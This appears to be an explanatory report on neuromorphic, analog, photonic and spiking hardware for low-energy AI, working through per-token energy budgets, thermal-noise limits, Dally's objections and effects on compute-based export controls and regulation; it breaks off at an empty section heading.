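# Neuromorphic and analog hardware for low-energy AI, and what it could mean for strategies built on computing power

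## How AI hardware uses energy, and what the alternatives are

Neuromorphic and analog chips are designed to run artificial neural networks on much less energy than conventional processors use. A neuromorphic chip borrows design features from the brain, such as placing memory beside each processing unit or passing signals only when there is new information to send. An analog chip computes with continuous physical quantities, such as voltage, current or light intensity, whereas a digital chip uses binary numbers. Some chips are both neuromorphic and analog. Today's large AI models run almost entirely on digital accelerators, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

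Interest in the alternatives comes from the cost of electricity, which affects who can afford to build AI. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centers' electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to around 950 by 2030. Companies and governments now plan around compute, meaning the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, or the hardware capacity to do it. Hardware that did the same work with a tenth or a hundredth of the energy could upset those plans.

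### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each layer holds a grid of adjustable numbers, the weights, and multiplies its input by that grid. If the input is a vector *x* with *n* entries and the weights form a matrix *W*, then entry *i* of the output is

y_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … + W_in·x_n

A neural network layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, an operation called a matrix-vector product. Each term is one multiply-accumulate (MAC), a multiplication whose result is added to a running sum, and engineers usually count it as two operations. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights and needs 16 million MACs every time it runs. Other steps come between these products, notably "attention", in which a language model relates the current piece of text to all the earlier pieces, but matrix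 products make up most of the arithmetic.

Training searches for good weights by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly. Inference is the use of the finished network, with its weights fixed. The distinction matters for hardware because inference only reads the weights, whereas training must also rewrite them many times.

### Why moving weights costs more than multiplying them

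A conventional computer stores data separately from the processor that does the calculations. In an AI server, the weights sit in memory chips next to the processor, and each weight must travel along wires before the processor can use it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 64-bit access to off-chip memory, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. These figures are for a long-outdated generation of chips (about 45 nanometres), so the ratio is a better guide than the absolute values. Memory speed has also lagged behind arithmetic speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the rate at which they could read memory rose 17-fold.

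How much data movement matters depends on what the model is doing. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it runs in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt in parallel, so each weight read from memory is used for every token in the prompt. In generation, which many engineers call decode, it produces tokens one at a time because each depends on the last. For a single user, each weight is then used in only one multiplication per token, and the processor must read the entire model again for the next token. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as often limited by arithmetic and generation as limited by memory.

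Patel and Singh give a simple bound on how fast memory lets a chip generate text. For one user, tokens per second cannot exceed memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fills 140 gigabytes, and Nvidia's B200 reads 8 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens per second, however fast it multiplies. Google's Ironwood TPU can perform about 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 7.4 trillion bytes per second, so it must do more than 300 operations per byte to stay busy, and generating text for one user requires only one or two.

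Data-center operators can partly remedy this by serving many users at once. The requests that a chip processes together share one reading of the weights, and their number is called the batch size. In simulations, *SPAD* (2025), a design study for specialized inference chips, found that large batches can push generation back towards the point where arithmetic is the limit. But batching doesn't reduce reads of the key-value cache, each request's own record of the text so far, which the chip must read again for every new token. Patel and Singh calculate that for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, this cache would reach 17.2 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens of context, slightly more than the 16 gigabytes of weights.

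Much of the case for alternative hardware is that it saves energy by keeping a model's weights in place instead of moving them between memory and processor. The saving is greatest at a batch size of one, when the chip handles a single request at a time, as in a phone or a robot. It shrinks in a busy data center, where a GPU may already spread the energy of reading the weights over hundreds of requests. A comparison with a GPU is therefore hard to interpret if it omits the batch size.

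### Two figures that need care

The usual measure of efficiency is TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second for each watt, which is equivalent to operations per picojoule. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists Nvidia's H100 at a nominal 3,958 TOPS and 700 watts, or 5.65 TOPS/W. That figure is a peak, and an H100 that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory falls far short of it. A rival chip with a higher peak may spend just as long waiting. Precision also affects the figure, because an operation on 4-bit numbers uses far less energy than one on 16-bit numbers but counts the same.

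An energy figure also has a system boundary, which may be one memory array, one chip, one board or the whole server. The boundary matters because a new chip can save only the energy used by the parts it replaces. In 1990 the Caltech engineer Carver Mead estimated in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* that a typical microprocessor used about a ten-millionth of a joule per operation and that the complete computer around it used a hundred times as much. The gap is smaller in modern AI servers but can still change a conclusion. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, counting accelerators, host processors and memory, idle standby machines, and the building's cooling and power conversion. A narrower method, which counts mainly the active accelerators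 and samples busier machines, gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt.

### Families of alternatives

Mead's paper also helps explain why the alternatives differ from one another. He estimated that a digital operation used about a million times as much energy as switching a single transistor, and he attributed the excess to wiring and logic. Wiring accounted for a factor of about 100, because most of the energy went into charging wires and very little into the transistors at the end of them. Logic accounted for a factor of about 10,000, because roughly that many transistors had to switch to carry out one operation. These are round numbers for the chips of 1990, but the division is still useful because reducing each loss requires a different kind of machine. Designers can reduce the wiring loss in digital or analog technology by keeping data close to where it is needed. They can avoid the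 logic loss only by letting the physics of the device perform the operation.

**Digital event-driven chips** aim to reduce the wiring loss. They divide their memory among many small cores, and a core sends a message only when one of its units has an output, so zeros use little energy. In a spiking neural network, these messages are brief pulses. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 of these cores, each of which runs its neurons as small programs and stores their weights and state locally (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*). The savings depend on activation sparsity, the share of a network's intermediate values that are zero. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) notes that as activity rises, carrying messages takes more energy and the advantage shrinks.

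IBM's NorthPole is a closely related digital chip that doesn't use spikes. According to IBM's 2023 paper on the chip, *Neural inference at the frontier of energy space and time*, it uses no off-chip memory and intertwines computing with on-chip memory. Any design of this sort has limited capacity, because only a small amount of fast memory fits on a processor. The first chip from Groq, a company that built conventional digital accelerators around on-chip memory, holds 230 megabytes, and Patel and Singh note that a 70-billion-weight model needs hundreds of these chips. Ma and Patterson report that Cerebras, which made a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer, and Groq both later had to add external memory because language models had outgrown what their chips could hold.

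**In-memory crossbars** address both losses. A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The cell's electrical conductance represents a weight, and the voltage on an input wire represents an input. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is conductance times voltage. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents that meet on an output wire add up. The total on output wire *i* is therefore

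I_i = G_i1·V_1 + G_i2·V_2 + … + G_in·V_n

which is the equation for a neural-network layer with conductances in place of weights. The grid computes a whole matrix-vector product in one step, and the weights stay where they are. The catch lies at the edges. Digital inputs have to become voltages, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) has to turn each output current back into a number. Xu and colleagues warn that converters, calibration and imperfect memory cells can cancel the savings at the level of the system, and that attention does not map naturally onto a crossbar. In-memory computing need not be analog, either. Samsung has built memory chips with ordinary digital arithmetic units next to the memory banks.

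**Photonic processors** do the multiplication with light. In the most common design, beams pass through a mesh of interferometers, devices that split and recombine light. Voltages on the mesh set the weights, and the light is multiplied by them as it travels through. Patel and Singh judge that the conversion between electronic and optical signals takes most of the energy and chip area. Because no practical optical memory exists, the weights and the key-value cache also remain in electronic memory, and reading them still takes energy and time.

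**Machines that compute by their own dynamics** are the furthest from current practice. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tracking a quantity that decays over time. A digital computer runs a loop that updates the quantity in many tiny steps, while an analog computer has a circuit whose voltage obeys the same equation, so the user can simply read the voltage. For optimization, engineers design larger circuits whose low-energy states correspond to good answers, then let them settle. A network of coupled oscillators, for example, settles into a pattern of phases. For sampling, other designs use thermal noise, the random jitter in any warm circuit, to draw the random samples that a digital chip would have to calculate. Ulmann and colleagues explain that an analog machine that has to tolerate small disturbances can solve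 exactly the same problems as a digital one, so any advantage must lie in speed or energy.

### "Neuromorphic" and "analog" are different things

People often treat "neuromorphic" and "analog" as synonyms, which they nearly were in the 1980s. Mead introduced "neuromorphic" for analog circuits that ran transistors at very low voltages, where current depends exponentially on voltage, much as it does in a nerve membrane. His 1990 paper describes a silicon retina by Misha Mahowald, in which a network of resistors averaged the light falling on neighbouring pixels without a program.

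Neural networks in software developed separately from neuromorphic hardware. Mead (2022) recalls in the retrospective *Neuromorphic Engineering* that the first issue of the journal *Neural Computation*, in 1989, contained papers on both, and that the software branch came to dominate the industry because demand for better computer games had produced powerful GPUs. In 2012 AlexNet, a network trained on two GPUs, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and investment followed. Google began work on a custom chip for neural networks the next year.

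Brain-inspired hardware grew larger by becoming digital. IBM's TrueNorth, which came out of a US military research program in 2014, had a million digital neurons and ran on about 65 milliwatts. Intel's Hala Point, which Sandia National Laboratories received in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. The most prominent neuromorphic machines are therefore not analog, as this selection shows. Its entries for signals and memory mostly follow Katti and colleagues.

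| Hardware | Signals | Where the weights sit | Brain-inspired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Digital | Separate memory chips | No |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Digital | On the chip, in each core | Yes, event-driven |
| IBM NorthPole | Digital | On the chip, among the computing units | Yes, without spikes |
| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg University) | Mixed analog and digital | On the chip | Yes, spiking |
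| IBM HERMES | Mixed analog and digital | In the crossbar that does the arithmetic | Disputed |
| Interferometer mesh | Optical (analog) | Electronic memory, then settings of the mesh | Usually not |

HERMES is "disputed" because Katti and colleagues list it among neuromorphic processors, while IBM Research presents it as an analog AI chip. Specialists also disagree on what "neuromorphic" means. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for brain-inspired design of hardware and algorithms in general, which includes NorthPole. *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies* (Muir and Sheik, 2025) ties it to continuous real-time operation and sparse, event-based communication, which fits Loihi 2 much better than NorthPole.

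*What is neuromorphic about neuromorphic computing?* (Chakrabartty, Thakur and Andreou, 2026) argues that most current platforms merely emulate neural dynamics on digital logic and so use the full energy of digital computation for every spike. The paper doubts that this approach can decisively beat GPUs, which are already excellent digital simulators. In Mead's terms, the digital neuromorphic chips have recovered some of the wiring loss but none of the logic loss. That seems a fair description, though it does not settle whether the wiring savings are large enough to matter commercially.

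### Strategies that depend on compute

A compute-centric strategy treats control of large amounts of compute as the main source of AI advantage or the main point at which to regulate AI. Companies, regulators, and governments that restrict exports each have their own version.

A company following this strategy builds or rents more data centers than its rivals because it expects more compute to produce better models and let it serve more customers. The five largest technology companies together spent more than $400 billion on data centers in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Patel and Singh cite.

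States restrict chip exports to hold back competitors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips suit this purpose better than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from particular buyers, and a few firms dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the lithography machines that manufacturing requires.

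Regulators use compute to decide which AI developers deserve attention. Sastry and colleagues stress that large training runs are detectable, because they use thousands of chips and a great deal of power, and that officials can measure and verify how much computation they use. Some laws therefore attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

More efficient hardware would affect these strategies differently. If a new chip used a tenth of the energy but still needed the most advanced factories, export controls would keep much of their force, but a large training run would become harder to spot from its power draw. An analog chip that an older factory could make would threaten the controls more directly. A machine that settles into its answer performs no obvious sequence of operations for a regulator to count. Sastry and colleagues list progress in hardware among the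 limits of governing AI through compute and recommend that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control.

Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether neuromorphic or analog hardware will work at the scale of current AI, for training as well as inference, and still save energy when the whole server is counted. The second is how, if so, it would affect competition between companies and between states, and rules that rely on counting compute. Chip measurements mainly help answer the first question. The second also depends on who could manufacture the new hardware, who could buy it, and whether the firms with the most compute today would end up with even more.

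## What physics says about the possible savings

How much energy a new kind of chip could save depends on where a conventional chip uses it. Rough estimates of the energy used to generate one token show a very different breakdown when a chip serves one user than when it serves a hundred.

### An energy budget for one token

The energy needed to generate one token is roughly

E = (W · b · e_read) / B + W · e_MAC + E_conv + E_comm

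Here W is the number of weights, b the number of bits in each, e_read the energy to read one bit from memory, B the batch size and e_MAC the energy of one multiply-accumulate. E_conv is the energy used to convert between digital and analog signals, which a digital chip doesn't need to do. E_comm is the energy used to move intermediate values around the chip. Only the first term shrinks as the batch grows, because requests can share the weights but each has its own numbers to multiply by them.

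*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the energy to read one bit from external memory at about 5 picojoules. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, uses the same figure in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023). His *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* (2021) gives 0.2 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication and 0.1 for the addition that follows. For a model with one billion 8-bit weights, reading all the weights once therefore takes 40 millijoules (a billion weights × 8 bits × 5 picojoules), and one multiplication and addition per weight takes 0.3 millijoules.

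With a batch of one, the total is 40.3 millijoules, and reading the weights accounts for 99% of it. An otherwise identical chip that never moved its weights would use 134 times less energy. With a batch of 100, each request's share of the reading energy falls to a hundredth, or 0.4 millijoules, and the total per request falls to 0.7 millijoules. The chip that never moved its weights would then use only 2.3 times less energy. Batching removes 39.6 of the 40 millijoules that in-memory computing is meant to save, and it works on hardware that data centers already own.

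The result depends heavily on how much energy arithmetic uses. The 0.3 picojoules above is for an old 45-nanometre process, and at that level reading and arithmetic use equal energy at a batch of about 133. Dally also reports a 5-nanometre Nvidia test chip that reached 39.1 TOPS/W on 8-bit numbers, or about 0.05 picojoules per MAC, at very low voltage and with half of its inputs set to zero. With that chip's figure, the two are equal only at a batch of nearly 800. More efficient arithmetic therefore makes memory matter more again, unless operators can batch more requests. The estimate for reading may also be too low, since a 48-millimetre round trip across a GPU can add as much as 4.8 picojoules per bit to the 5 for the memory itself.

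### Where batching stops helping

Large batches slow down replies to each user. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, explains that an operator gets the most tokens from each GPU by batching many users together, but that very fast replies require shrinking the batch towards a single user. Nvidia's GPUs now reach around 250 tokens per second for a single user, and Dally hopes for 2,500 or 5,000. The demand for faster replies comes from AI agents and from models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

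Batching doesn't reduce reads of the key-value cache. If each user's cache holds 100 megabytes, reading it adds 4 millijoules to every token at any batch size. At a batch size of 100, the total is then 4.7 millijoules per token, and the weights account for less than a tenth of that. A crossbar that stores fixed weights would not reduce the energy used to read the cache, which is the largest part of the total.

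Dally compares Nvidia's Hopper GPU with a version that has ten times the memory bandwidth, both running a model with 20 billion weights. The extra bandwidth raises output 8.9-fold when each token must arrive within 20 milliseconds, and 3.6-fold at large batch sizes. These gains are in speed, not energy, but they suggest that batching only partly relieves the memory problem, even in a full data center.

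### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar removes the first term of the budget by doing the arithmetic where the weights are stored. Suppose two rows of the grid carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the cells where they cross one column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens. By Ohm's law the cells pass 2 and 3 microamperes, and by Kirchhoff's law these currents add up to 5 microamperes at the end of the column, which is the sum 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30. All the other columns receive the same two voltages and produce their own sums at the same time, so a 256-by-256 grid performs 65,536 MACs in one read.

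Conductance can't be negative, but weights often are. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (Trejo Pizzo, 2025), a design study, therefore uses two cells per weight, so that the chip can subtract one current from the other. It also accounts for the resistance of the wires in real grids, which makes the voltage drop along each row so that distant cells receive less than they should. Each cell has its own transistor as a gate to keep current from leaking along unintended paths through neighbouring cells.

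The cells also use energy. During a read, each cell dissipates power equal to the square of the voltage times the conductance (V²G). Trejo Pizzo recommends conductances above roughly 775 microsiemens for cells that conduct through a thin filament, because a thinner filament is only a few atoms wide and its conductance changes in jumps. With 0.1 volts across it for 10 nanoseconds, a cell at that level uses 78 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule). That is more than the 51 femtojoules Nvidia's test chip needed for a whole 8-bit MAC. Less conductive cells would use proportionally less, so energy use depends heavily on the choice of memory device.

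### Why each extra bit costs four times as much

Heat makes the electrons in any conductor jitter, and this noise blurs the current that the column delivers. If G is the total conductance of the column and Δf the bandwidth of the reading circuit (roughly one divided by the read time), the noise current has a typical size of √(4kTGΔf), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. The largest signal is V·G. If neighbouring levels must lie m noise-widths apart, the number of levels L that the circuit can tell apart is

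L = V·G / (m · √(4kTGΔf)), and so L² = V²G / (4m²kT · Δf)

The quantity V²G/Δf is power multiplied by time, which is the energy of one read. The minimum energy is therefore 4m²kT·L². One more bit of precision doubles the number of levels, L, and so quadruples the minimum energy.

The energy needed for digital multiplication grows far more slowly with precision. In long multiplication, every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, so, as Dally points out, the energy grows with the square of the number of bits. The table compares the two, taking m = 6, which Trejo Pizzo associates with about one error in a billion reads.

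| Precision | Minimum read energy for a whole analog column | Relative to 4 bits, analog | Relative to 4 bits, digital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.15 femtojoules | 1 | 1 |
| 6 bits | 2.4 femtojoules | 16 | 2.25 |
| 8 bits | 39 femtojoules | 256 | 4 |
| 10 bits | 625 femtojoules | 4,096 | 6.25 |
| 12 bits | 10,000 femtojoules | 65,536 | 9 |

At 8 bits, the thermal-noise minimum of 39 femtojoules covers the whole column, so with 256 rows it comes to 0.15 femtojoules per MAC, more than 300 times below Nvidia's test chip. At 12 bits the minimum rises to 39 femtojoules per MAC, which removes most of the advantage. Analog arithmetic therefore suits neural networks, which tolerate low precision, but is a poor fit for most scientific calculation.

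Real cells also have errors that more energy doesn't fix. Flicker noise, a slow wandering of the current, grows in proportion to the current, so a stronger signal doesn't improve precision. Designers can avoid the highest energies in the table by splitting an 8-bit weight between two 4-bit cells and combining the results digitally. This doubles the number of reads but avoids the 256-fold increase in energy. Higher precision also lowers efficiency in working hardware. Katti and colleagues list IBM's HERMES at 9.76 TOPS/W in its low-precision mode and 2.48 in its high-precision mode.

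### Sharing the converters

The ADC at the end of a column does one conversion for all the cells in it, so the conversion energy per MAC is the energy of one conversion divided by the number of rows. If a conversion takes 2 picojoules, a figure chosen for illustration, a column of 256 rows uses about 8 femtojoules per MAC on conversion. With only 16 rows, that rises to 125 femtojoules, which is more than the digital MAC it is supposed to replace would use.

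Taller columns spread the energy of each conversion over more cells, but they also produce sums with a wider range. The product of two 8-bit numbers can need 16 bits, and the sum of 256 such products can need 24. Doubling the rows adds one more bit. If thermal noise limits the converter, keeping that bit quadruples the energy of a conversion while only doubling the number of cells that share it, so the conversion energy per MAC doubles. Taller columns save energy only if the converter discards the lowest bits and the network works well enough without them.

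These figures are enough to add a crossbar to the token budget. A billion weights fill about 15,300 grids of 256 by 256. Each grid takes in 256 values and sends out 256, so at 8 bits per value the grids move 62.5 million bits in total. Dally puts on-chip communication at about 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre, so if the bits travel 10 millimetres on average, communication takes about 0.06 millijoules. For simplicity, the table uses the same traffic for the digital chip and leaves out the key-value cache.

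| Millijoules per token | Digital, batch of 1 | Digital, batch of 100 | Crossbar, any batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 40 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Conversion | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Communication | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Total | 40.4 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

On these assumptions, the crossbar uses about 270 times less energy than a digital chip at a batch of one (a single user) and about five times less than one at a batch of 100. The second advantage disappears if the crossbar takes its 8-bit inputs one bit at a time and splits each weight between two cells, because it then needs 16 reads and 16 conversions instead of the one of each assumed in the table. That raises its total to about 1.4 millijoules, which is nearly twice the digital chip's total at a batch of 100 but still far below its total at a batch of one.

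### When spikes beat numbers

Spiking networks are designed to reduce the energy used by the arithmetic itself. A spike is all or nothing, so the unit that receives it adds the weight to a running total and needs no multiplier. But a single spike carries little information, so in rate coding, a common scheme, a unit represents a larger value by sending more spikes. Representing a 4-bit number, which has 16 possible values, takes up to 15 spikes, and an 8-bit number takes up to 255.

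Davidson and Furber (2021), in *Comparison of Artificial and Spiking Neural Networks on Digital Hardware*, worked out how few spikes a spiking network must send to use less energy than a conventional one. Both work at the University of Manchester, which developed the SpiNNaker neuromorphic machine, so hostility towards the field is unlikely to explain their result. They compared a conventional network with a rate-coded copy of it on the same 22-nanometre digital technology. Their unit of energy is one addition, about 60 femtojoules. A multiplication uses five units, a read from local memory five and a write one.

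For each connection, a conventional network reads the receiving neuron's running total (5 units of energy), multiplies (5), adds (1) and writes the total back (1), using 12 units in all. A spiking network skips the multiplication, but it uses the remaining 7 units for every spike. It therefore saves energy only if a neuron sends fewer than 12/7 (about 1.7) spikes for each value it conveys. This comparison leaves out reading the connection's weight, which takes 5 units in both networks. Including it raises the totals to 17 and 12 and lowers the threshold to 1.4. The threshold falls further, to 1.3, if a write takes as much energy as a read, which Davidson and Furber assume at first before counting a write as a fifth of a read.

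Spiking hardware uses less energy than a conventional chip that processes every value, including zeros, when the share of active units multiplied by the average number of spikes each one sends is below the threshold of 1.4. If active units average five spikes, more than 72% of units must stay silent. If they average 15, more than 90% must. But some conventional chips can skip zeros, so they benefit equally from silent units. To use less energy than those chips, spiking hardware must average fewer than 1.4 spikes per active unit, however sparse the network is.

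Communication sets a separate limit on the number of spikes, which Davidson and Furber leave out of their calculation. When a chip sends a layer's values in a fixed order, the order shows which unit each value came from. A spike can arrive at any time, so it has to carry its sender's address. In a layer of 4,096 units an address takes 12 bits, so spikes use fewer bits than 8-bit numbers only if units send fewer than 0.67 spikes each on average. Against 4-bit numbers the limit falls to 0.33, and more compact formats would lower it further.

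Davidson and Furber argue for codes in which each spike carries more information. They cite networks whose units fire at most once per inference, or as little as 0.24 times on average. At 0.24 spikes per unit, the corrected energy figures above imply that a spiking network would use about a sixth of the energy of a conventional one that processes every value. It is not yet known whether such networks can match the accuracy of conventional ones on demanding tasks.

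### How far digital chips can still improve

Crossbars and spiking chips compete with digital arithmetic that is also becoming more energy-efficient, so the least energy it could physically use matters. The lowest limit comes from Landauer's principle: erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or three billionths of a picojoule. No practical transistor can work at this limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its state.

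Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic minimum energy for CMOS, the technology behind almost all digital chips. They assumed that one reliable transistor switch takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches. They then added the energy to charge the wires, which depends on the wires' length and capacitance and on the square of the voltage. They drew values at random from all these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation.

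That is 207 times better than Nvidia's H100, after adjusting for the H100's 16-bit arithmetic. The uncertainty is large, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. GPUs have doubled their energy efficiency roughly every 2.7 years, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about two decades. A new kind of chip that needs ten years to mature will therefore have to compete with digital chips much more energy-efficient than today's.

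The estimate leaves out analog and in-memory designs, as well as reversible logic, which can in principle avoid Landauer's limit by recovering the energy stored in its circuits. It mainly counts wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the movement of data to and from external memory. A digital chip could therefore reach the minimum energy for arithmetic and still use 40 millijoules reading the weights for a single user.

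Writers on neuromorphic hardware sometimes put the minimum energy per operation much higher. Katti and colleagues cite Ho's paper, among others, for a CMOS limit of around 100 femtojoules per operation, but that is about 500 times the estimate in Ho's paper for 4-bit arithmetic. Existing hardware already uses less than 100 femtojoules. An Nvidia test chip reached 95.6 TOPS/W with 4-bit numbers (Dally, 2023, *Hardware for Deep Learning*), which is about 10 femtojoules per operation. The chip measures only 0.15 square millimetres and the figure excludes external memory, but the result shows that digital arithmetic still has much room to improve.

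A newer analysis from Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Tennessee is more favourable to alternatives. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, estimate that switching one advanced transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules (thousandths of a femtojoule), about a hundred times the minimum for reliable digital logic. A complete digital MAC takes 100 to 5,000 femtojoules in their accounting, because it involves thousands of switches and the wires between them. They conclude that better transistors alone won't deliver very large savings, and that designers should look for circuits that do a MAC with a handful of charge transfers. They add that neural networks can tolerate occasional errors, so their hardware may be able to run below the minimum energy for reliable logic.

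Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times better than current systems. They assume that current systems use 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, but an H100 at its peak 16-bit rate uses about 0.7. Measured from that peak, the target is an improvement of 7 to 700 times. A GPU waiting for data uses much more energy per operation than it does at its peak, so the improvement for a real workload lies somewhere between the two comparisons.

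### The argument from the brain

The most popular case for neuromorphic hardware relies on a comparison with the brain rather than on such budgets. Riaz (2026) gives a typical version in *Scientific American*. The brain runs on about 20 watts, uses energy only where there is activity and stores memories in the same connections that process signals, so computers that copy these features might close the gap with it.

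The brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible on 20 watts. A chip that shares some of the brain's features won't necessarily match this, because nobody knows which features are responsible. Besides firing sparsely and keeping memory local, the brain is wired in three dimensions, runs its parts slowly and uses learning methods that researchers don't fully understand. A chip that copies the brain's spikes may lack whatever lets them use so little energy in tissue.

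IBM's TrueNorth, a chip designed around the brain's architecture, ran a million digital neurons on 65 milliwatts, or 65 billionths of a watt each. The brain runs about 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, or about 0.23 billionths of a watt each. By this rough comparison, TrueNorth used about 280 times as much power per neuron, even though its neurons were much simpler than real ones and had only 256 connections each.

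Katti and colleagues report that the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 watts, of which about 1.67 go to communication and only 0.05 to computation. This suggests that hardware should imitate how the brain communicates. If silicon follows the same pattern, shortening wires and sending fewer messages will save more energy than making multiplication more efficient.

A data center draws millions of times as much power as a 20-watt brain, but it serves very many people. Google estimates that a median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, which is as much energy as a brain uses in 43 seconds. A person who takes longer than that to write a similar reply uses more energy than the machine, not counting the energy used to train the model. For short text tasks, the brain's efficiency therefore doesn't show that current hardware is thousands of times worse than it could be. The comparison is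 more informative for robots and for devices that have to process video and sound all day on a small battery.

### Dally's objections and the replies to them

Nvidia's Bill Dally has opposed in-memory, analog and neuromorphic computing since at least 2018, when he dismissed all three at a machine-learning conference (De Maesschalck, 2018, *NVIDIA disses alternative architectures at machine learning event*). Nvidia has an obvious interest in the matter, but his objections are specific enough to check against the budgets above.

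Dally treats spikes and analog signals as two more number formats and judges them like any other, by how much energy it takes to move and multiply them and how accurately they represent a value. In a public debate in March 2022, reported in Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?*, he argued that spikes do badly on this test because they represent numbers inefficiently. The break-even figures for rate coding support his argument.

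Meanwhile, digital formats have become very compact. Nvidia's current 4-bit format gives every 16 numbers a shared scale factor, so each number actually takes 4.5 bits. Dally says engineers get almost the accuracy that 6 bits used to give by cutting off rare extreme values and using the 16 available levels for the common ones. Analog circuits are most efficient at low precision, so digital hardware has improved in the same range where analog would have to outperform it.

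The main objection to analog designs is that low-energy multiplication doesn't guarantee a low-energy system. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* reports critics' argument that these designs incur a penalty once conversion, storage and communication are included. According to Dally, arithmetic took 47% of the energy in one Nvidia research accelerator, and buffers and data movement took the rest. If an analog circuit did all the arithmetic using no energy and nothing else changed, the chip would still use more than half as much energy as before. To save more, the design would also have to eliminate much of the data movement.

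Dally also points to how much digital chips have improved. The inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU rose about 1,000-fold in ten years, and Dally attributes only a factor of 2.5 to better manufacturing. Smaller number formats contributed a factor of about 16, instructions that do more work at once 12.5, and skipping zeros 2. Power per chip more than doubled over the same period, so the gain per watt was closer to 430-fold. Engineers cannot repeat all of these gains. They have already cut number formats from 32 bits to 4, which leaves few bits to remove, and Dally concedes that the next steps will be harder.

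Defenders of analog chips disagree with Dally about how much conversion matters. Katti and colleagues argue that for chips like HERMES, the energy used by the converters is a secondary problem, and that variation between memory cells and the small number of weights per chip matter more. The crossbar budget supports their view if the columns are tall and each result needs one read, but supports Dally's if each result needs many reads. Measurements on real chips are needed to determine which case applies.

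Defenders of spiking hardware reply that critics count spikes wrongly. According to Physics World's account of the 2022 debate, Ralph Etienne-Cummings, who works on brain-inspired sensors at Johns Hopkins University, said that the information lies in the intervals between spikes. A single spike that can arrive in any of 16 time slots conveys as much as a 4-bit number, so it can replace 15 spikes. But the receiver may have to wait for all 16 slots, and a digital chip that updates its neurons in every slot uses energy while it waits. Kwabena Boahen of Stanford University put more emphasis on stacking circuits in three dimensions, which would shorten the wires. Stacking addresses the communication problem better, but conventional chips can use it too.

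Another reply is that the comparison favors GPUs because researchers develop models that run well on the hardware they have. Today's dense networks therefore suit GPUs and put sparse or analog machines at a disadvantage. When an audience member raised this "hardware lottery" after the 2026 lecture, Dally agreed that it exists and called it "a very good thing". The point is fair, but it counts against alternative hardware as much as for it, because a chip that needs a new kind of network has to wait for someone to invent one as capable as those already in use.

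The two sides disagree less about small devices. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued alongside Dally in 2022 and doubted that analog technology could support large networks, but he suggested augmented-reality glasses as a use for a neuromorphic chip. In Physics World's *Experts debate the possible paths to human-like AI* (2022), Giacomo Indiveri of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich argues for wristbands that monitor the body's signals and cameras that detect falls at home. Such devices run at a batch size of one, where keeping the weights in place saves the most energy.

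## Measurements on analog chips

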